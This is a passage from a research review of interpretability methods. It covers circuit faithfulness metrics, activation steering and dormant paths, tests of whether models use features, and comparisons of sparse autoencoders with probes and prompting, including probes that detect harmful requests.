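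McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where after one attention layer was ablated, another compensated for part of the lost effect. They also found late MLPs that normally make the most likely token less likely. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar effect in Haiku, where a late latent makes "Austin" less likely just as the model is about to output it. Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the logits with how much the output changes when that component is ablated.

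A circuit's score depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. Researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 8. The circuit contributes 2, and the other components contribute 6, as they do on every question about a capital. If researchers set the other components to zero, the logit falls to 2 and the circuit scores 25%. If they set them to their average over such questions, the logit stays at 8 and the same circuit scores 100%, because it now only has to pick the right capital rather than do the whole task.

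Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor choices of this kind can considerably change the scores of published circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit runs, and some circuits are less affected by this than others. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which ablation was used to produce it.

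Finding where a model recalls a fact does not necessarily show where to change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the name of a subject so that a model could no longer say, for example, that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring activations had the most effect in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Changing the weights of an MLP there could make the model give a different city. The edit's success seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

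In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is easier to edit in the layer where patching locates it. They found essentially no such relationship, and edits often worked well in layers where restoring activations had done little. Patching may still correctly identify where the model retrieves the fact, but a successful edit does not confirm this, because a new answer written into one layer can override what the other layers supply. Makelov and colleagues suggest that part of the mismatch arises because an edit to an MLP's weights can work through a dormant pathway, a direction that the model never uses to recall the fact.

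## If steering a feature changes behaviour, does the model use that feature?

A toy model outputs 3a + ReLU(c − 5), where c lies between 0 and 2 on every ordinary input. Raising c from 1 to 11 adds 6 to the output, because ReLU(11 − 5) = 6, so steering with c has a large and repeatable effect. But ReLU(c − 5) is zero for any c up to 5, so the model's output on ordinary inputs depends only on a.

The term with c is a dormant path, a connection in the weights that ordinary inputs never activate. If c happens to be high whenever a is high, a probe on c will predict the output perfectly. Then c passes both common tests, decoding and steering, although the model never uses it.

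### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li distinguish between control and use, and add two other claims, association and sufficiency. Association means that a feature tracks a concept, and sufficiency means that the feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour.

To test sufficiency and use, they exchange natural values between matched prompts. Prompt A shows the behaviour and prompt B does not. Let Y(A) and Y(B) be the strength of the behaviour on each, and let Y(B, z) be its strength on B when the researcher sets the feature to z. The feature's natural values on the two prompts are z_A and z_B. The natural contrast is the average of Y(A) − Y(B) over all pairs, and the first two tests measure what share of it an exchange of values can move:

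installation = average of [Y(B, z_A) − Y(B)] / natural contrast

removal = average of [Y(A) − Y(A, z_B)] / natural contrast

For the third test, rescue, the researcher edits an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the behaviour change on prompt A. They then restore the feature to its natural value while the earlier edit stays in place:

rescue = average behaviour regained / average behaviour lost to the earlier edit

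In the toy model, suppose a and c are both 2 on prompt A and both 0 on prompt B, so the outputs are 6 and 0. Copying a from A into B raises B's output from 0 to 6, so installation is 1. Copying a from B into A lowers A's output from 6 to 0, so removal is also 1. Copying c in either direction does not change the output.

| Claim | Evidence that Che and Li ask for | Result for c in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
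| Association | The feature separates the two kinds of prompt on new data | Perfect |
| Control | Steering has the predicted effect, with the value reached compared with the natural range | Strong, but only far outside the range |
| Sufficiency | Installation | 0 |
| Use | The larger of removal and rescue | 0 |

### A latent for unfamiliar names

Che and Li applied these tests to two published latents in Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found them in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) by looking for latents that distinguish films, songs, cities and basketball players the model knows from ones it doesn't. One latent is more active on unknown names and the other on known names. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline to answer almost every question about unknown entities.

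The steering result held up on 400 new questions about unknown entities, where steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li call this abstention, which includes saying that the film or player doesn't exist. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the scoring, since the original study's string-matching rule would count 92% of the steered answers as abstentions.

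But steering pushed the latent's value before its threshold to about 118, nearly four times its unsteered maximum on these kinds of question. Without steering, the median was 4.8 and the maximum was 31.7.

Che and Li therefore set the latent to 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its ordinary values, at the last token of the name. Abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the latent to 118 at the same token raised abstention to 49.0%. The original steering had a larger effect partly because it also changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

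These numbers don't show that the latent has a threshold like the toy model's. Setting the latent to its natural value moved it only about a tenth as far as setting it to the high value. If the effect were proportional, it would be about a tenth of 12 points, or 1.2 points, which is well within the interval. With or without a threshold, ordinary variation in the latent at this token is too small to explain much of the model's abstention.

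The exchange tests gave a similar result. On 148 matched pairs of questions, the model abstained on 30% of those about known entities and 58% of those about unknown ones. Installing the unknown-entity latent's observed values reproduced 12% of this difference, and removing them eliminated 7%. For the known-entity latent, the figures were 5% and 20%. All four intervals include zero, but they are wide. The interval for the 12% estimate runs from −10% to 34%, so the latent might still account for up to a third of the difference.

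A separate experiment tested the known-entity latent more precisely. It used pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Over 500 such pairs, Gemma's answers were 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the entire residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the other prompt recovered 10.6 points of this gain. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that improved accuracy was therefore present at that token, but this latent did not carry it.

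### Features that pass the tests

A small effect at natural values is informative only if the same test can detect large effects. To check this, Che and Li used the method of Arditi and colleagues to fit a refusal direction on pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. They set the projection at one token to its average on the "refuse" prompts, and refusals rose by 29 points on 100 new prompts. This shows that a natural value at a single token can change behaviour substantially, although refusing on instruction differs from refusing a harmful request.

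The strongest results came from subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Che and Li took 147 latents from a circuit published by Marks, Rager and colleagues, treated them as one feature and tested them on new nouns. They scored the model's behaviour as the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb, which averaged 4.10 after singular subjects and −3.21 after plural ones. Giving the latents their singular values after a plural subject raised the score to 3.71, a change equal to 0.95 of the difference between those averages. Removing the latents also eliminated 0.95 of the difference. When an edit to the embeddings lowered the singular score to 2.89, restoring the latents brought it back to 3.95, recovering 0.88 of the loss.

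A set of 147 latents across six layers can pass more easily than one latent at one layer. Still, random sets of the same size with similar activity changed the score by at most 0.65, so editing many latents at once doesn't by itself explain the result.

The result also depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. The simplest method adds the required change along each latent's decoder direction. Re-encoding the edited activation doesn't return exactly the requested values, because the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's. Che and Li also tried a method that searches for an edit whose re-encoded values match the requested ones almost perfectly. This edit was less faithful to the model's behaviour, with an installation of 0.80 and a rescue of 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's latents, so an edit can match the latents more closely while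 matching what the model uses less closely.

### Opposite results in two models

A single latent might fail because the autoencoder split the feature into several pieces. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests with a difference of means between unknown and known entities, which doesn't rely on an autoencoder:

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
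| Unknown-entity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Unknown-entity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

In Llama, setting the direction to its natural value in questions about known entities raised the abstention rate from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown entities. But removing the direction from questions about unknown entities lowered the rate only from 75% to 72%. A second copy of the information would produce this pattern, as it did with the two attention heads that carry the same information.

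The Gemma direction behaved more like one of several parts that the model needs together. A simple example is the output ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 5), where each c is 0 for a known entity and 2 for an unknown one. The output is 3 for unknown entities. Removing one part lowers it to 1, which removes 0.67 of the output. Installing one part for a known entity raises the sum of the parts only to 2, which is below 5, so the output stays at 0.

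Neither explanation fits the rescue results neatly. If an earlier edit had erased both of Llama's copies, restoring one should have brought the behaviour back, but it recovered only 0.26 of the loss. The earlier edit may have changed something else that restoring the direction cannot repair, and later layers may respond differently to an already edited state. Che and Li suggest that such compensation could also make Llama's removal figure of 0.07 too low.

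Even when removing a feature strongly affects a behaviour, the model may be able to produce that behaviour another way. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that behaviour suppressed by fixing certain latents could return while those latents stayed at or near their fixed values. This happened in several kinds of task. They distinguish a causal handle, which changes a behaviour, from a complete bottleneck, through which the behaviour must pass. Their results come from deliberate changes to the activations, so they don't show that the behaviour would return on ordinary prompts.

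### Trying more than one strength

Researchers often check a latent's label by steering with it at one strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a 2026 analysis of feature steering, reports that raising a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1 changed a model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The model mentioned tennis only at a coefficient of 2, so someone who had tried only the first setting would probably have doubted the label.

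Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose testing a whole grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are a single latent, several latents together, and random directions that disturb the activations by a similar amount. They swept one latent in Qwen3 1.7B whose most active examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts", and another whose examples were about humans creating art:

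| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer latent: answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Art latent: answers with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

Increasing the disclaimer latent made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model often adopted a contemplative voice and described itself as deep in introspection, but only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer example. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, the model referred to itself as a collective "we" in every answer, and most of the text was as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents and found no other coherent switch, so it is unclear how common they are.

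The rows of the grid can show effects that don't appear when single latents are edited. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three produced text laid out like a recipe with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. An automatic check found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for matched random directions and none of 360 for five other sets of three latents. Those other sets often damaged the text in different ways, so the size of an edit doesn't determine its effect. But all these edits were large, and the grid is better at testing whether latents can control the model's behaviour than whether the model uses them.

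### Latents that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested smaller edits on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Classifiers using latents at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, but many of the latents tracked the answer letter, the order of the options, the wording of the prompt or the topic. The researchers filtered these out, checked which of the rest pointed towards particular answers, and kept 55 for the main interventions.

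The researchers set each latent to zero, to its average, or to 1, 2 or 4 standard deviations above its current value. They then measured the correct answer's logit minus that of the strongest wrong answer. Editing the selected latents at the question or option tokens changed this margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. Edits to the selected latents corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones.

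The selected latents had more influence than random ones, but editing them was of little practical use, since it corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. At the last token of the prompt, they moved the margin less than the random latents did. The direction of an effect was also unstable when the researchers changed the prompt format or the order of the options, which fits what Hoang and colleagues found when they ablated the same latent in different contexts. These latents therefore do not appear to be a general mechanism for errors, but the researchers edited one latent at a time, so they could have missed a mechanism spread over many.

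### Does steering recreate a state the model uses?

The best evidence that an edit changed a model's internal state is that later steps of the computation use the new value correctly. If someone changes a model's internal counter from 3 to 5, the instruction "double it" should give 10 and "add one" should give 6. An edit that only made "10" more likely would favour 10 after both instructions.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal value for that part without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for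 control edits. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. They found the same pattern in a Mistral model.

This is strong evidence of use, but it comes from a model they had trained to track a state by a known rule. They next examined function vectors, which researchers make by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Adding such a vector can make the model perform the task when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. In one setting each for Qwen and Llama, chosen because steering worked well, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activation. These vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the correct activations into the steered layer and all later ones, while vectors of natural size had little effect.

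Copying the whole natural activation into that one layer also had less than 2% of the effect, so a slight error in the vector's direction does not fully explain the problem. Information about the task probably reaches the last token mainly in later layers, and the oversized vector changes the answer in another way. Steering was fairly specific in Llama, but in Qwen several other structured directions of the same size also worked.

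Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could put a model into the same state as steering does. Tokens can form only countably many prompts, so prompts can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Under fairly mild assumptions about the model and its training, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one of these points is zero.

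They also looked for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their method tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one that reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The prompt whose activations were closest to the steered ones was usually the original prompt, on which the unsteered model behaves normally.

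The theorem covers only exact matches. A random edit of one part in a billion would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, but it would almost certainly not change the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come to the steered state, which matters more for deciding whether the steered model is working normally. Their search found large distances, but it could not cover all longer prompts.

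### The case for steering as evidence

A model can use a feature even when only a large edit to that feature changes its behaviour. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to push latents beyond their observed range to get interesting behaviour from Claude. They suspect this is because they moved one latent at a time, whereas several related latents are active together on ordinary text. Likewise, in the four-part example for Gemma, the model uses all four parts, but a researcher who can move only one has to raise it to 8, four times its natural maximum, to get the usual output of 3. Setting that part to a value within its natural range would have no effect, even though the model depends on it.

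An edit that is much too large can also have useful effects. *MoRFI* (2026) used steering to reverse a difference in activations between two versions of a model. The best edits pushed activations well past the levels they were meant to restore, yet the accuracy gains carried over to a separate test set. The paper suggests that later layers may turn a range of imprecise states into similar outputs.

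Steering is more informative when the output is measured at several steering strengths. In the toy model, plotting the output against c would show a flat line across the natural range and a rise only after 5. An effect that begins within the natural range and grows steadily is less likely to come from a dormant path, though it can still be too small at natural values to explain the behaviour.

Specificity also helps, as it did with the Portuguese directions, whose ablation barely affected other languages.

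Evidence that a model uses a feature is most convincing when independent tests agree. Refusal directions distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and they have a clear effect at values the model normally produces. Adding them causes refusals, and ablating them prevents many refusals. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats steering as evidence that a feature is sufficient in a particular context and ablation as evidence that it is necessary on the inputs tested, and it bases claims about a feature on both. A developer who just wants to change a model's behaviour may only need to know that steering works.

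### What natural values can miss

Tests at natural values can also make a feature look less important than it is, and their results depend heavily on the choice of tokens. When Che and Li replaced the refusal projection at one token with its average on the "answer" prompts, refusals fell by only 6 points. Ablating the same direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that the model hardly uses the direction.

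The natural range depends on the inputs measured. Che and Li's maximum of 31.7 comes from 400 short questions about four kinds of entity. Another kind of text might activate the latent more strongly, so a path that looks dormant on one dataset may be active on another. Che and Li's known and unknown entities also differ in more than familiarity, so part of the natural contrast may have nothing to do with the feature.

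An intervention can combine values that each occur naturally into an activation that would not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that mean-difference edits, autoencoder reconstructions and swaps along learned directions moved activations away from the natural distribution.

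Such a departure is harmless to a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Researchers can tell these cases apart in a toy model, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

Checking the natural range does not catch every dormant path, as the patch between France and Italy showed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of swapping one direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. If swapping the whole activation has almost no effect but swapping one direction within it has a large one, the edit has probably made the model do something it doesn't do by itself. In the experiment by Makelov and colleagues, patching the misleading direction reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while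 patching the whole MLP gave −8% on the same measure. The comparison isn't decisive, because the direction they considered valid also had a larger effect than the whole activation at its site.

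## Do sparse autoencoders do better than simpler methods?

Someone who wants to catch harmful requests or change a chatbot's behaviour needs to know whether a particular latent works better than a simpler method, such as a linear probe or a well-written prompt, but may not care whether the model uses that latent. Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with such methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model towards one, and the autoencoders have mostly done worse. Their defenders reply that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

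### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token, using five methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For the autoencoder probes, they encoded the same activations with Gemma Scope's autoencoders, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

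The latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, because the autoencoder computes them from the activation. But they could make the information easier for a probe to learn. If one latent already tracks basketball, a probe needs few examples to find it and is less likely to pick up coincidences in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected autoencoders to help most when examples were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts.

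One study tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help someone who already had the five ordinary methods. For each task, this person tries every method on validation data, picks the best, and then measures it on the test data. An extra method can make the result worse. If an autoencoder probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.88 on the test, while logistic regression scores 0.91 on both, the person picks the autoencoder probe and the test score falls by 0.03.

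With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful average gain when data was scarce or one class was rare. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, so for those two conditions the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both. The researchers replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

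A latent can detect less than its label suggests. In one test, a latent labelled as active on mentions of living rooms recognised sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using latents from the whole prompt instead of the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking each latent's highest value across the prompt raised the share of tasks that autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they also used every token, through learned attention weights, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports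 that promising results kept disappearing in this way once the team found a strong enough baseline.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar comparison in 2025 on a task closer to practical use. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request that the model just had to repeat in capital letters.

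A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single autoencoder latent could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over to new jailbreaks better than a probe that could use every coordinate. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

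Part of the problem is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. Harmful intent also may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, which would limit even a perfect autoencoder. Or it may be such a combination but the dictionary lacks some of the concepts, which would be a flaw in current autoencoders. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

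The team lowered the priority of its research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It gave more weight to the accumulation of negative results across studies than to its own results. In one of those studies, Farrell and colleagues found autoencoders less effective than simpler methods for making a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons. SAEBench, a suite of tests for autoencoders, now includes a version of that experiment, so researchers can check whether newer designs do better. On the probing tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

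### Steering towards a concept

The largest comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with automatically written labels. A language model wrote examples of text containing each concept for the supervised methods to learn from. The autoencoder method used the latent that carried that concept's label.

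To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. An answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore earns nothing. For each steering method and concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts. These are averages over the four layers:

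| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection result is weaker evidence against autoencoders than the AUROC of 0.695 alone would suggest. That score came from choosing the latent with the matching label. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to choose the latent that best separated the two classes, the AUROC rose to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a much better detector than the one chosen by its label. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, which suggests that the test was also fairly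 easy.

Picking a better detector did not improve steering, though. Prompting worked best by a wide margin, and subtracting two averages also beat the autoencoder. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the autoencoders' poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

### A reply with different labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation by labelling the latents another way. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and checked whether a high share predicted the tag. To match a tag well, a latent had to be active on most posts with the tag and on few others. They discarded rare tags, filtered out latents that scored low on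 an existing measure of steering ability, and kept the 50 best matches.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents and scored the answers by AxBench's method. On several forums, the scores roughly matched the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues had reported in AxBench, which was about 0.6 on this model. Autoencoder latents had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher.

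The change in labels and latents appears to explain most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random Neuronpedia latents with their existing labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the rest of their set-up can't account for much of the improvement. Removing the filter for steering ability made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for every latent, but AxBench describes choosing a strength for each concept.

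A wrong label can make a good latent look useless. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised things connected with Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If steering with this latent filled the model's answers with Italian cities, a judge checking for researchers' names would give it a concept score of zero.

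But Jørgensen and Hansen also changed which latents they tested. Their selected latents steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels. AxBench requires a latent for every concept on its list, whereas their method keeps the latents and tags that fit each other best. The tags may also be easier targets, since prompting scored higher with them too. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher if they had trained it on the new ones.

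The reply is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels describe, and that AxBench's scores understate this. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept still can't count on the dictionary having a suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

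### Finding what nobody labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept at the start. They think autoencoders have the advantage when the task is to discover the concept.

Their examples include research on which news headlines attract readers. An autoencoder trained on headlines produced latents for many concepts, including protests, economic inequality, how-to instructions and cats. A researcher can check which latents predict the number of clicks and then read their labels. The researcher may already be familiar with a concept found this way but not know that it predicts clicks.

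Inspecting a sparse autoencoder's latents helped Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind find a flaw in their data on harmful intent. They looked at the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to recognise questions instead of harm, so they cleaned the data before comparing the methods. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The linear probe outperformed the sparse autoencoder in that comparison, but its near-perfect score depended partly on the autoencoder's help in cleaning the data.

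Kantamneni and colleagues found a more surprising error in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it contradicted the labels did look ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the label on 25%. The true error rate may be lower, since human judges in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels. Where the models' majority verdict differed from the label, the latent agreed with the majority more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. This is probably because the regression had learned some of the labelling errors, while the latent had never been fitted to the labels.

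Simpler methods could find these problems too. Most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that logistic regression marked as ungrammatical were also in fact ungrammatical. In another dataset, a latent for full stops revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later ran an ordinary classifier for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They made both checks after finding the problem with an autoencoder, so the signs were easier to recognise. An autoencoder also separates patterns that a single classifier combines into one score.

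Peng and colleagues' distinction is useful, but the negative results still count somewhat against autoencoders. Researchers can use an autoencoder to discover only the concepts in its dictionary. If no latent captures harmful intent well, a researcher who had never thought of harmful intent would be unlikely to discover it by reading the latents' labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

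These cases are also mostly discoveries about data. Smith and colleagues point out that one could use an autoencoder for Gemma 2 to clean a dataset before training a probe on a larger model, because the text matters, not which model reads it. To discover how a model works, a researcher must then intervene on it, as Lindsey and colleagues did after finding the "rabbit" latents in Claude.

### Can AI agents do the searching?

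Reading through a dictionary of 131,072 latents is slow, so it would help if AI agents could do it. SAEScientist-Bench, a set of 20 tasks that Tan, He and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B, tests part of this. The agent writes short texts, up to 64 at a time, and gets back the latents that are most active on them. If the target is Portuguese text, a good agent also writes English sentences about Portugal to rule out latents that respond to the topic instead of the language. The agent keeps testing texts until it is ready to submit one latent.

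Kimi K3 had the highest overall score of the agents, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored within a point of Kimi K3, which is less than the variation between runs. The latents the agents chose were nearly as good as the experts' at separating texts, but not at steering. The agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements.

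Each task names the concept, so the benchmark doesn't test discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. An agent that does well can find the latent for Portuguese when asked. Noticing an unexpected latent and recognising its importance is a different skill, and it is harder to score because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025, the Google DeepMind team applied its reasoning about autoencoders to its whole research programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team plans instead to choose problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for the eventual goal. One such task is detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks.

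Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so researchers can't check the features an autoencoder finds against one, and low reconstruction error is a poor substitute for that check. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should already make something new possible. Google DeepMind also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only after these have failed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, where simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

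Pragmatic interpretability allows curiosity-driven research, provided it has a time limit and ends with a proxy task to check the result. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair argument against applying the approach everywhere, but it gives no reason to think that autoencoders in particular are such a breakthrough, and researchers with limited time still have to choose what to work on.

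Joshi and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Success on a proxy task doesn't show when a method will also succeed under other conditions. This can be a serious problem, as when several of the deception probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed once the prompts changed. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent has passed a harder test than most, but the team still chose the new jailbreaks used in that test.

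Joshi and colleagues see causal analysis as a complement to proxy tasks. If researchers know that a probe reads a state on which the harmful answer depends, and not just a by-product, they have reason to expect it to work on a new jailbreak that relies on the same state. Smith and colleagues similarly concede that they found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much to conclude from any one success or failure, because the next task might suit the method better or worse.

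### Benchmark scores and causes

Even the highest detection score is evidence only of association. In AxBench, the difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940), but the difference of means steered more than twice as well, which no one could have predicted from the detection scores alone.

Steering scores measure the effect of an intervention, but the method with the most control may reveal the least about the mechanism. A prompt changes the activations in every layer, so its success doesn't show which changes matter. Editing one latent is more specific, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm what a latent represents. However, they fixed each latent at values from 100 to 575 and chose the value with the best score, without accounting for the latent's natural range. Showing that the model uses the latent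 would require exchanging natural values, as Che and Li did.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because AxBench and the 113 probing tasks all start from concepts that people can describe. If a model computes with a quantity that no human language has a name for, a latent could match that quantity exactly and still fail all of these tests.

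## What have these methods shown about deployed models?

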